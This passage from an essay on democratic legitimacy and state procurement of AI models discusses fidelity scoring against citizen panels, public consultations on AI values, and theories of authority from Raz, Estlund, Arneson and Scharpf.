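5. The committee compares each model with the panel on two things: whether it reached a similar outcome, and whether its reasons reflected the same concerns, priorities and limits.
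6. Agencies give the closest model a significant preference when they buy.

The panels judge a model's reasons separately because officials use them. A judge who adopts a model's draft also adopts its argument, and the argument shapes later cases. Testing each field on its own could give the police and the army different models.

The panel is supposed to resist political capture because its members are chosen by lottery, with new people each round. The commission is easier to pack with partisans, so Frazier and Reddie would copy the rules of the US Sentencing Commission, which writes guidelines for federal judges. One party can hold only a bare majority of its seats, members serve staggered six-year terms, and the president can remove them only for cause.

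These protections are weaker than they look. The Sentencing Commission belongs to the judicial branch, while CAISI answers to the commerce secretary, who in 2025 used its report on DeepSeek to call foreign AI dangerous. Unfilled seats also left the Sentencing Commission without enough members to amend its guidelines from 2019 to 2022. In 2025, the Supreme Court let President Trump dismiss members of other agencies with similar job protection while their lawsuits continued.

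A fair lottery doesn't determine how a panel works, either. *Does party ideology matter in the commissioning of deliberative mini-publics?*, a study of European panels drawn by lot, finds that Social Democratic governments are more likely to let citizens write their own recommendations. Under the American proposal, the panel wouldn't write any questions, so a government that wanted favorable scores would do best to influence the committee that picks the cases and prepares the files.

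### Two models and three benefit claims

Suppose a state wants a model to advise officials on disputed benefit claims. Each of 100 panel members gives a decision and a main reason in every case. A model's outcome score is the number of members who made the same decision, and its reasons score is the number who gave the same main reason. (The formula and all the numbers are invented, since the proposal doesn't include a formula.)

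| Case | Most of the panel | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman didn't report three months of cleaning work while she nursed her dying mother | 70 would recover the money without a fine | No fine (70), because fines cost too much to collect (15) | No fine (70), because she was nursing her mother (55) |
| An appeal came two days late because the agency wrote to an old address | 80 would hear it | Hear it (80), because two days do no harm (20) | Hear it (80), because the agency made the mistake (60) |
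| An anonymous caller accuses a father of fraud | 65 would keep paying him during the inquiry | Keep paying (65), because his children need the money (30) | Stop paying (35), to protect public money (30) |
| Average score | | Outcome 72, reasons 22 | Outcome 62, reasons 48 |

Model A's decisions match the majority's every time, so it would win a test of outcomes alone. If reasons count equally, Model B scores higher, 55 to 47. Model B's better score for reasons matters because reasons help predict what a model will do in untested cases. If the agency found a cheap way to collect fines, Model A might start fining people like the woman in the first case.

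But Model B would also have stopped a family's income on the word of an anonymous caller, which most of the panel opposed. It keeps its lead unless outcomes make up more than about 73 per cent of the score, so whoever sets the weights can decide which model wins. The committee also has to judge when two reasons are the same, and it might use another AI model for this, as researchers often do. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to write 3,000 test questions from rules that Americans had voted on, and then to rank the answers of competing models. In a government contest, one supplier's model would then influence which supplier wins.

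### When the average answer is almost nobody's

Suppose another panel rates how freely adults should be able to carry concealed guns, from 0 (never) to 10 (without a permit). Of the 100 members, 48 answer 1, 46 answer 9 and 6 answer 5. (These numbers are also invented.) The mean is 4.9 and the median is 5, so a model that answers 5 seems to match the public closely, even though only six of the members agree with it.

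Frazier and Reddie expect this on abortion, firearms, immigration and how elections are run. On such subjects they would drop the comparison with the average and check only that the model treats the opposing sides fairly.

*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful test for deciding which subjects should get this treatment. It proposes that the public help write the rules for state-backed models, with Denmark as the example, and that a deliberative body mark each rule as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A rule counts as contested only if the disagreement persists after informed discussion, belongs to a whole group rather than a few individuals, and concerns values rather than facts. The minority's version then stays in the text with equal standing. Beltoft and colleagues have tested the procedure only in a simulation, in which the text stayed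 stable even when half of the citizens acted in bad faith, provided that three-quarters of the deliberative body acted in good faith.

A model that briefs a legislator should present both sides, but this is little use to a clerk who has to grant or refuse a gun permit today. The clerk needs a rule, which has to come from a law passed by a vote.

### Mistakes, coaching and sameness

A panel can be wrong, and a model then scores well for sharing the mistake and loses points for a better answer. Frazier and Reddie admit this and reply that the score is only information. Officials could still buy a model that departs from the panel if the law or the evidence justified it, but the public would know. This is reasonable but hard to reconcile with a "significant preference" in procurement. A preference large enough to win contracts gives suppliers a reason to copy the public's errors, while a smaller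 one gives the panel little influence. The scheme also needs a legal check before scoring. If panel members judged fraud cases partly by the claimant's nationality, a model should not gain points for doing the same.

Suppliers will also train for the test, so the cases stay sealed until it begins. However, most commercial models run on their suppliers' computers, so a supplier could read the cases as soon as the commission submitted them. The commission would have to run the models on government machines or use each case only once. A supplier could still hold its own panels and train on their answers. The resulting model might reason more like the public, or it might only have learned to write explanations that panels like.

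The nearest existing test, *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), raises the same worry. In the study, 4,088 Americans each chatted for about ten minutes with one of six leading models. Most discussed policy proposals, of which there were 65, while a control group talked about travel. The researchers compared the changes in people's views with those in four earlier deliberative polls, in which random samples of citizens had read balanced briefings, questioned experts and discussed the same proposals. Unlike the chats about travel, the chats about policy moved opinion in broadly the same direction as the polls. But the polls narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, while the chats left it unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues advise against training models to match the polls, because a model could produce the same shift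 in opinion by quite different means.

Frazier and Reddie also worry that if every office uses the model closest to the public's reasoning, officials' proposals may all start to look alike, because officials pick up habits of thought from the model they use. Their only answer is that the process must be designed to prevent this, though the separate tests for each field would help a little. The danger may exist even without their scheme, since the six models in *DeliberationBench* influenced people in strikingly similar ways.

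Technical subjects are harder still, because most people have views about going to war but few have views about how much capital a regional bank should hold. The committee would explain the facts and arguments for the panel to weigh. Frazier and Reddie concede that in the most specialised fields the panel will follow the most persuasive expert, so the score will partly measure agreement with the committee. For bank capital, it might be more honest to publish the experts' own judgement under their names.

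### Public exercises on AI values

Companies and researchers have asked the public about AI values several times, though the exercises described here were not used to choose between suppliers. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an early one in 2023. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 Americans proposed 1,127 rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on them. After the researchers removed duplicates and nonsense, 275 rules were left.

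The researchers used software to sort the voters into two groups with different opinions, then scored each rule by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement rather than by overall popularity. A rule supported by 90 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other scored 0.36, well below the cut-off of about 0.72, even though it would have had 65 per cent support overall if the groups were the same size. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the exercise amounts to a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the rates mostly answers that objection, but it also removes the disputed rules, so the final list gives a model the least guidance where people disagree most.

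The researchers then trained two otherwise identical models, one on the public's rules and one on Anthropic's. About half of the ideas in the two sets of rules overlapped, though the public put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test and did about as well as the other model at language and maths. Both models reflected liberal opinion better than conservative opinion. In 2024 Anthropic took a principle on disability rights from the exercise and added it to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

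*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that major AI companies have explored these methods without meaningfully adopting them, and that they have little incentive to give up control. This is a good argument for working through procurement, because a government that buys models can supply that incentive.

In August 2025 OpenAI tried a different method, asking about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible answers to each of a set of difficult requests. A reasoning model ranked the same answers by OpenAI's published rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that people agreed with the rules about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes the responses suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest after an internal review. It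 did not check the final wording with the participants.

The Swiss developers of Apertus found much more agreement when they surveyed 163 Swiss residents about a charter of 11 principles they had written. *Apertus* (2025) reports that, leaving out neutral answers, an average of 97.3 per cent thought chatbots should follow the principles. But the principles included giving clear and accurate answers and preventing harm, which hardly anyone opposes. The two surveys differed too much to compare directly, but people probably agree more readily about abstract principles than about actual answers. If so, Frazier and Reddie are right to test models on cases.

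Longer discussions have also become more common. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents with help from experts, in a forum with Meta, Microsoft and four other companies. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, they were wary of letting agents handle medical or financial matters, but more open to it if the user had to approve the final step. A month earlier, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's AI law, according to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. In both cases, people other than the participants decided whether to act on the results.

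### Who takes part, and whether governments follow

The people who take part in a citizens' assembly can be far from a random sample, even when the invitations are sent at random. For an assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025, the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen residents. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 734 answered a questionnaire, 177 of them (about one in 40 of those invited) were willing to attend for four days, and 40 took part.

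| | Answered the questionnaire | Volunteered | Took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 734 | 177 | 40 |
| With a university-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| On the political right (8 to 10 on a ten-point scale) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

The organisers corrected some of the imbalance by weighting the final draw. They could not correct for differences they had not measured, such as distrust of universities, which could lead someone to throw the letter away. The 40 participants made 20 proposals and asked that everyone remain free not to use AI. This request is directly relevant to states that require people to use an AI assistant.

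Governments often adopt only some of what citizens' assemblies recommend. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, had promised to pass on the proposals of the 2019–20 climate convention "without filter". Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025), in *Policy impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*, find that the government implemented 20 per cent of them as written and 51 per cent in modified form. It preferred incentives to regulation, and detailed proposals to vague ones. Small places can do better. *2025 review*, from a German site that promotes assemblies, reports that the Bavarian municipality of Kircheseeon plans to carry out almost all of its panel's 73 recommendations. Machani, Averchenkova and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Deliberative Mini-Publics*, conclude from cases in Belgium, Ireland and Sweden that such panels need strong political commitment to have an impact.

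Frazier and Reddie cite British Columbia and Ireland as precedents, and both held referendums that show how far the wider public agreed with their citizens' assemblies. In British Columbia, 57.7 per cent voted in 2005 for the electoral system that an assembly had recommended, just short of the 60 per cent required. Four years later, only 39 per cent voted for it. Irish voters legalised abortion in 2018 by about two to one, close to the split in the assembly that had discussed it. In 2024 they heavily rejected two amendments on the family and care that also grew out of an assembly, though the government had weakened the assembly's wording on care.

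### What a panel adds to an elected parliament

A companion proposal, *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026), would give citizens more power than fidelity scores do. A council of 100 people, selected by lottery to serve for two years and briefed for three months, would choose three constitutions for AI models. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its model on one of them. Frazier argues that Congress is badly suited to the job because a large share of Americans would reflexively reject whatever it decided.

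That is an argument about perceived legitimacy, and it might apply to the council too once it had made an unpopular choice. Voters also choose the members of a parliament and can remove them, which they can't do with a council chosen by lot. A citizen who dislikes the panel's decision will almost certainly never sit on a panel herself. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises such panels for promising "democracy without politics". The criticism is fair if panels replace parties and elections, but weaker if they advise politicians who still have to win elections.

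A panel can add a say on the particular decision. Its members would spend days reading a model's answers to a disputed benefit claim, which hardly any member of parliament will do. Their judgement would count as real input if it could change which model the state buys, and that depends on how large their preference is. A law could make the panel's choice the default and let a minister overrule it only with published reasons, which would keep the decision with someone voters can dismiss.

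A panel can also hear from people whom elections serve badly. Frazier and Reddie propose that the panel for immigration courts reflect the demographics of the communities that appear before them. This gives some protection to a minority that is repeatedly outvoted. But someone who shares an asylum seeker's demographics may never have faced an immigration judge, so the draw should include people who have. Whether they make up a tenth of the panel or half of it could change which model wins, so this is a political question that Parliament should settle in the statute before the draw.

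## Whether good results can make up for a missing say

Panels take time and money, and a government that feels sure of its choice may see no point in them. If a careful trial showed pupils in El Salvador learning twice as fast with the AI tutors that President Bukele's government picked, the government would have chosen well, though apparently without asking parents or the legislature. Similarly, China's regulator may have made chatbots safer, and a European standards committee may choose a sensible limit for unequal errors, though nobody voted for either.

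Some philosophers think that being right is enough, or nearly enough. Their best argument works for some AI decisions and fails badly for others.

### Raz's service conception

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that an authority is legitimate when it serves the people who obey it. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, calls this the most prominent and influential theory of legitimate authority. For Raz, having authority over someone means being able to give her a duty by telling her what to do. The duty gives her a reason to follow the order and a reason not to act on her own reasons against it. For example, if a referee sends a footballer off, the footballer should leave the pitch even if she is sure she touched nobody.

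On Raz's view, an authority has this power over a person, on a particular subject, if four things are true:

1. It bases its orders on reasons that already apply to her, such as her own health.
2. She acts on those reasons better by following the orders than by trying to judge for herself.
3. On this subject, it matters more that she gets the answer right than that she decides for herself.
4. She can find out that the first three are true.

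The list includes neither elections nor consent. According to Kirby, Raz thought consent could be decisive only for a regime that just fell short of the other conditions. Critics have often complained that Raz's account leaves out any special bond between a government and its people. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz considered whether consent, or belonging to a community, could create such a bond.

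*Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) explains the theory with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member may not care about the toys, but she wants the club to run well, and it probably runs better if the board makes the rules. She gives up very little by leaving this decision to the board. So the rule binds her, even if the board never explains the ban. Much government software buying is similar, and few people feel wronged by a ministry's choice of payroll system.

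### Two medical assistants

Suppose two AI assistants answer questions about medicines, and one is safer. People who try both pick the safer one 60 per cent of the time. A government testing agency, which can put thousands of questions to each and have doctors mark the answers, picks it 85 per cent of the time. (These numbers are invented.) Suppliers keep releasing new versions, so the choice has to be made repeatedly. Over 100 choices, a person who judges for herself gets about 60 right, while one who follows the agency gets about 85 right.

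The first three premises are fairly secure. The agency wants the same thing as the patient, the agency is better at finding it, and hardly anyone's life is better for having personally chosen a program that checks doses.

The example also shows why Raz wants an order to replace a person's own reasons instead of adding to them. If the patient's mistakes are independent of the agency's, the two disagree in 43 of the 100 cases. The agency is right in 34 of those and the patient in 9. If she overrules the agency in half of their disagreements, with no skill at choosing which half, she gets 72 or 73 right answers. She does best if she gives her own impression no weight.

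A vote can do as well as the agency. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician, calculated how often a majority is right when voters judge independently and each is right more often than not. Scharpf points out that Rousseau had anticipated the idea.

| Who decides | Safer assistant chosen, out of 100 choices |
|---|---|
| One person | 60 |
| One person who overrules the agency in half of their disagreements | 72 or 73 |
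| The agency | 85 |
| A majority of 25 people | About 85 |
| A majority of 101 people | About 98 |

So a government that asks nobody may get worse results as well as deny its citizens a say. But Condorcet's argument assumes that voters judge independently and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. People who have all seen the same advertisement may make the same mistake, and counting more of their votes doesn't correct it. If the dangerous assistant is also the friendlier one, most people may prefer it, and then a larger vote is more likely to go wrong. The agency is the safer choice for medicines because its judgment doesn't depend on how the assistant comes across.

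Even here, the sum justifies less than a government might want. A hospital pharmacist who picks the safer assistant 90 per cent of the time would do worse by obeying the agency, so on Raz's theory it has no authority over her on this subject, though a law would normally cover her anyway. The sum also gives people a reason to follow the agency's findings, which is different from a reason to ban the other assistant. If the agency publishes its ranking, anyone who follows it benefits without a ban. A ban helps only people who ignore the ranking and patients whose clinic chose the assistant for them. And the agency's mistakes affect everyone who follows it at once, which is a good reason to keep both products on the market and test them again.

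The fourth premise also places a requirement on the agency. Patients can't judge whether medical answers are correct, but they could see how the agency's earlier findings compared with later reports of harm, if the state lets people publish such reports. China's claim to have made chatbots safer is weak on this point.

### Choosing a political outlook

Now suppose the two assistants are equally accurate but differ in outlook. When asked about immigration or taxes, one gives conservative arguments more often and the other gives progressive arguments more often. A ministry wants to give one of them to every pupil and claims that its experts pick the better outlook 85 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for ordinary people.

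It is hard to see where the 85 could come from. With the medical assistants, doctors counted the answers that would have hurt a patient, and doctors of any party would arrive at nearly the same count. Here someone has to mark the experts' picks, and the mark measures how often the experts agree with the marker. If the experts preferred the conservative assistant in 85 of 100 comparisons, a marker who always thinks it better gives them 85, and one who always thinks it worse gives them 15.

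Arneson (2019), in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, reaches the same conclusion, although he is much more willing than most philosophers to judge governments by their results. We can test how much people know about public affairs and how well they reason about reaching a goal. But people can use those skills for bad goals as easily as good ones, and Arneson thinks we have no idea how to construct a neutral test of who knows what justice requires.

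There may still be a right answer. Raz thought so, because he held that people have reasons to act whether or not they believe they do. But a citizen would have to be able to tell that the ministry had found the right answer. Placani doubts that she can when it is vague what reason requires, since she then can't settle whether obeying brings her closer to it. According to *Authority and Expertise*, an expert's authority makes up for the other person's unreliability, so it fails if obeying the expert brings back much the same problem. A patient can check an agency's record without being a doctor, but a citizen needs political judgement to tell which ministry has the right politics, and the ministry says she lacks that judgement.

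The third premise also fails, or at least becomes very doubtful. Raz put great weight on autonomy, by which he meant that people partly make their own lives through their choices. Working out one's politics is part of making one's own life in a way that choosing dosage software isn't. Placani notes that someone may be unable to say whether being right is worth more than deciding for herself, because the two values have no common scale. In that case the theory gives her no answer.

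Kirby finds a conflict in Raz's work. Raz wanted people who obey an authority to rely on their own judgement that it deserves obedience, which requires the fourth premise. But he also thought that governments may promote a true idea of the good life among citizens who have false ones, which the premise rules out. Without the premise, a ministry that happens to hold the right outlook may put it into every pupil's assistant, and the pupils have to take the ministry's word that it is right. That seems a strong reason to keep the premise, even if Raz didn't always do so.

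Most real assistants get both kinds of question. The safer medical assistant will also be asked about abortion and assisted dying, and the agency's record on doses doesn't show how the assistant should answer those questions. A government can follow the agency on doses and leave the other questions to a rule on even-handedness, or to the user.

### What makes you boss?

In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) argues that even real expertise does not by itself give someone the right to rule. He calls the mistaken inference the expert/boss fallacy and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Doctors are a poor comparison, because their right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most people have never consented to their government in this way.

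His religious example is the most persuasive. One of the world's religions might be true. If knowing the truth gave people the right to rule, believers in that religion could rightfully rule everyone else, including people who sincerely doubt it. Very few of us would accept this, even among those who are confident that their own religion is true.

Estlund therefore requires a justification that is acceptable to every qualified point of view. Crazy and vicious views don't qualify, so a racist who wants to rule other races can't block a justification. But a qualified view can still be mistaken. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund discusses giving economists extra votes. He can object without doubting the economists himself, because it is enough that some reasonable citizens could.

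The medical testing agency would probably pass this test, because hardly any reasonable person would reject counting dangerous doses. The ministry that picks a political outlook would fail it. So Estlund and Raz agree about both examples, but they disagree about the agency's mistakes. On Raz's theory, a pharmacist who judges better than the agency has no duty to follow it. Estlund compares democratic laws to a jury's verdict. A jailer may not release a prisoner he privately believes is innocent, because the verdict of a fair trial that tends to find the truth has moral force even when it is wrong. In the same way, if parliament sets up the agency by law, with published criteria and a right of appeal, its rules can bind people in the 15 cases where it picks the worse assistant.

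The jury comparison doesn't support every procedure that treats people equally. A coin toss treats citizens equally because none of them can influence the result, but nobody would accept laws made that way. Estlund concludes that democracy needs some tendency to reach good decisions, though it needn't be the most accurate method available. A vote has little of that tendency when councillors approve "digital services" without knowing that the phrase means a language model.

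In Cato Unbound (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan replied that "because I know best" is a much better answer to the question of who is boss than "because there are more of us". He also found the test of general acceptability very close to a circular defence of democracy. Caplan is partly right, because Estlund leaves the list of disqualified views open, and the test's results depend a good deal on who fills it in.

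In a reply that Caplan quotes in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Jason Brennan argues that badly informed people should not have power over others, not that experts should rule because they are experts. His argument counts against any minister who picks an AI assistant for a million pupils without ever having used one. But it doesn't establish who should choose instead, so a testing agency can't rely on it without a further argument.

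Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, thinks that Raz gives the wrong kind of reason for authority. If a retired accountant could fill in her neighbour's tax return better than he can, he would be foolish to ignore her advice, but she still can't order him to follow it, or complain that he has wronged her if he doesn't.

Simmons's distinction between justified and legitimate states leads to a similar result. He illustrates it with Robert Nozick's minimal state, which only protects people and redistributes nothing. Nozick thought such a state could be good to have. But if somebody forces one on people who never agreed to it, it has no more right to enforce justice than a group of its own subjects does.

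On this view, high test scores could show that a country is better off with AI tutors, but they couldn't give the Salvadoran government the right to impose the tutors. Malta is in a much better position, because adults there sign up for the course and the subscription themselves. Later results can't change how either government chose its supplier.

### Arneson's defence of judging by results

Arneson thinks this history has no independent importance. He is an instrumentalist, so he wants whatever system of government would have the best consequences, judged by impartial moral principles. Those consequences could include wealth and happiness, but also how far people treat each other as equals. *Defending the purely instrumental account of democratic legitimacy* (2003) gives his view that elected governments, when they are legitimate, are legitimate because over time they do better for people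 than any feasible alternative would.

Arneson holds that nobody has a basic right to a say and that experts have no basic right to rule, so he accepts much of Estlund's complaint. Selfless experts might write better laws and still leave people worse off, because having the vote may make citizens more public-spirited and more willing to cooperate.

He uses a beach rescue to argue for obeying the competent. A boat full of refugees sinks just offshore, and the sunbathers have a duty to help. A few of them have lifeguard training and can organise a rescue that saves everyone at little risk. The others then have a duty to obey the lifeguards, though nobody elected them or consented to their authority.

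In the beach example, the sunbathers obey the lifeguards to help save people who are drowning. In Raz's central case, people obey because it helps them act on reasons they already have, which are often about their own lives. The beach example therefore fits AI decisions in which the danger falls on third parties, such as patients in a hospital that someone attacks with the help of a model. It is probably the best defence of the US order against two Claude models, with the Commerce Department as the lifeguard. But the department published no evidence of the danger and set no end date, whereas everyone on the beach can see that people are drowning, and the lifeguards' power ends when the swimmers are ashore.

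Arneson also gives a good example of why elections alone are not enough. He imagines mid-twentieth-century Northern Ireland with full voting rights and free speech, but with a permanent Protestant majority that passes laws to keep Catholics down. Catholics can vote on these laws but always lose. Nobody in this debate thinks this kind of say makes such laws acceptable, which is one reason most theories don't let a vote take away basic rights.

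Arneson's results-based theory judges a system by how it works over time, so it doesn't excuse every choice that turns out well. Suppose ministers find the best supplier in 3 cases out of 10 without competitive bidding and in 6 out of 10 with it. A minister who skips bidding and gets lucky has made a good purchase, but an instrumentalist should still want competitive bidding because it works more often. The Salvadoran government would have to show that choosing AI suppliers without bids or votes generally works better than the alternatives, and one successful AI tutor would be very weak evidence for that.

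### The European version of the dispute

Political scientists have debated the same question about the European Union for decades, because most voters there feel far from the people who decide. Fritz Scharpf makes the main case for results in his 1999 book on European government. He argues that majority rule needs a shared identity, so that people who lose a vote trust the winners to look after them too. In his view, Europeans don't have enough of one, so the EU has to rely mainly on good results for its legitimacy.

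Scharpf did not mean this as an excuse, and he concluded that the EU was failing to deliver the output he demanded, a balance between open markets across Europe and social protection in each country. Its institutions find it much easier to strike down national rules than to agree on common ones.

Moravcsik and Sangiovanni reply in *On Democracy and “Public Interest” in the European Union* that this verdict depends on an idea of the public interest that Scharpf doesn't fully defend. He mentions preventing mass unemployment and extreme poverty and sharing taxes fairly. Almost everyone agrees with these goals, but people disagree when a policy helps some at the expense of others. Anyone who thinks that freer markets serve the public better can judge the same institutions a success.

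Scharpf's defenders could answer that he only wants to give national voters back the choices that integration took from them. Moravcsik and Sangiovanni don't think he can make this argument, because he accepts independent courts and central banks, which take choices away from voters because the results are better. So he has to say what counts as a better result.

Their criticism applies to AI almost unchanged. Google's tutor raised average maths scores in Sierra Leone, and the stronger pupils gained most. A minister who wants higher average scores will call that a success, but one who wants to narrow the gap between pupils may not, and a trial can't show which aim is right. Somebody has to choose the aim before anyone can justify a choice by its results, and the people who will live with those results have a strong claim to be consulted about the aim. The same is true when a government leaves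 the matter to experts, as the EU does with hiring software. This seems to me the most serious limit on how far good results can replace a say.

Schmidt thinks that, to some extent, good policies may make up for weak participation, and a great deal of participation may make a policy legitimate even if it doesn't work well. She denies that good procedure can make up for weak participation or bad policy, because officials can follow every rule without giving people a say or solving their problem. But bad procedure throws both the politics and the policy into doubt.

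The AI cases mostly support her on procedure. The European Ombudsman found no maladministration in how the Commission oversees AI standards, but a committee that voters can't remove may decide how unequal a hiring tool's errors can be. The Pentagon was entitled to change suppliers, but the way it punished Anthropic undermined a decision it could easily have defended.

Schmidt's claim that good results can replace a say is harder to assess, because it is partly about what is right and partly about how people react. She also wonders whether the two kinds of legitimacy can be separated, since voters punish governments for bad results. She may also undervalue procedure a little. She accepts that it is indispensable where voters are remote and results stay uncertain for years, and both conditions fit the EU's rules for hiring software. Appeals also improve results directly by exposing mistakes.

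Lacking a say in one decision is also less serious when people have a say in the whole system. Scharpf, drawing on the political scientist David Easton, notes that people may accept a policy they dislike because they accept the officials who made it, the constitution behind those officials, or the political community itself. South Korea's ministry never asked citizens whether they wanted a national model, but citizens can vote out the government that paid for it. Chinese users of approved chatbots have no similar recourse. A government can presumably lose this support if it keeps using its general mandate to cover decisions that people would have rejected.

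### What people accept in experiments

Researchers can test one part of this, whether people accept good results in place of a say. *The importance of input and output legitimacy in democratic governance* (Strebel, Kübler and Marcinkowski, 2019) reports a survey of 5,000 people in eight metropolitan areas of France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The survey included a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented options whose features vary at random, so that researchers can see which features drive the choices. The options were ways of governing that differed in how citizens took part, how the process worked, how good the results were and how much authority the governing body had.

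*Why it’s not just about the outcome* found that results had the largest effect on which arrangement people chose, whatever their general view of democracy. But participation and transparency also mattered, independently of the outcome. These findings contradict the common belief, which the study set out to test, that people stop caring about having a say when things are going well.

One limit of the experiment, especially relevant to AI, is that participants were told how good the results were. Outside an experiment, a parent doesn't know whether an AI tutor teaches well, and a job applicant can't see how many good candidates hiring software rejected. People who would accept good results in place of a say still have to decide whom to believe about the results.

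In *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union* (2020), Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich showed each of 572 people one of three versions of how the EU makes decisions, with politicians alone, an AI system alone, or both together. People rated politicians alone highest for input. They saw no difference in process and results between politicians alone and politicians with AI, but they tended to regard decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. The study tested AI systems that make political decisions, so it is only indirect evidence about a state's choice of AI systems for its citizens. It does suggest that people want a human to answer for the decision.

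In surveys, people tend to trust their own government to regulate AI more than they trust foreign ones. In the spring of 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate it effectively. The median across countries was 55 per cent for their own country, 53 per cent for the EU, 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. Trust in their own country ranged from 22 per cent in Greece to 89 per cent in India. In a British survey that the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes published in March 2025, 88 per cent thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that might cause serious harm.

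These answers are reasonable evidence that people accept some power to exclude dangerous products, but much weaker evidence about other forms of selection. Someone who wants a regulator to be able to withdraw a dangerous chatbot may strongly object to a ministry that makes her use a safe one. The Pew question is also about competence, so a Greek who expects her government to regulate AI badly may still think regulating it is the government's job.

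### Why acceptance doesn't settle the right to decide

Even much better surveys would not settle the original question, for two reasons that Simmons gives. First, calling a state legitimate is a claim about the state and its rights, and a survey of its citizens measures only what they think. Second, people have often come to believe in the rights of rulers who had nothing on their side except overwhelming power. If belief were enough, a government could make itself legitimate by indoctrination.

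People can also mistakenly reject a legitimate decision because someone has lied to them about it. A health ministry that withdraws a dangerous AI medical assistant after a fair process keeps its right to do so even if a false story about the withdrawal spreads online.

Acceptance still matters. If most claimants reject a benefits office's assistant, they may know something about it that the test questions missed, and officials should find out what. But approval from 70 per cent of people can't by itself bind the other 30 per cent. Simmons holds that a state can be legitimate towards some of its people and illegitimate towards others, so a high average approval rate may hide the group with the strongest complaint. In the invented city, most users were satisfied, but claimants who didn't use English got more than half of the wrong answers.

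A state's choice of AI creates an extra difficulty because the AI can influence what people think of the choice. An assistant that a government gives to millions of people is also a source of information about that government. If pupils approve of a tutor that the ministry chose for them ten years earlier, some of that approval may come from the tutor's influence. Researchers could estimate how much by comparing these pupils with others of the same age who used something else, but the comparison wouldn't show whether the ministry had the right to choose.
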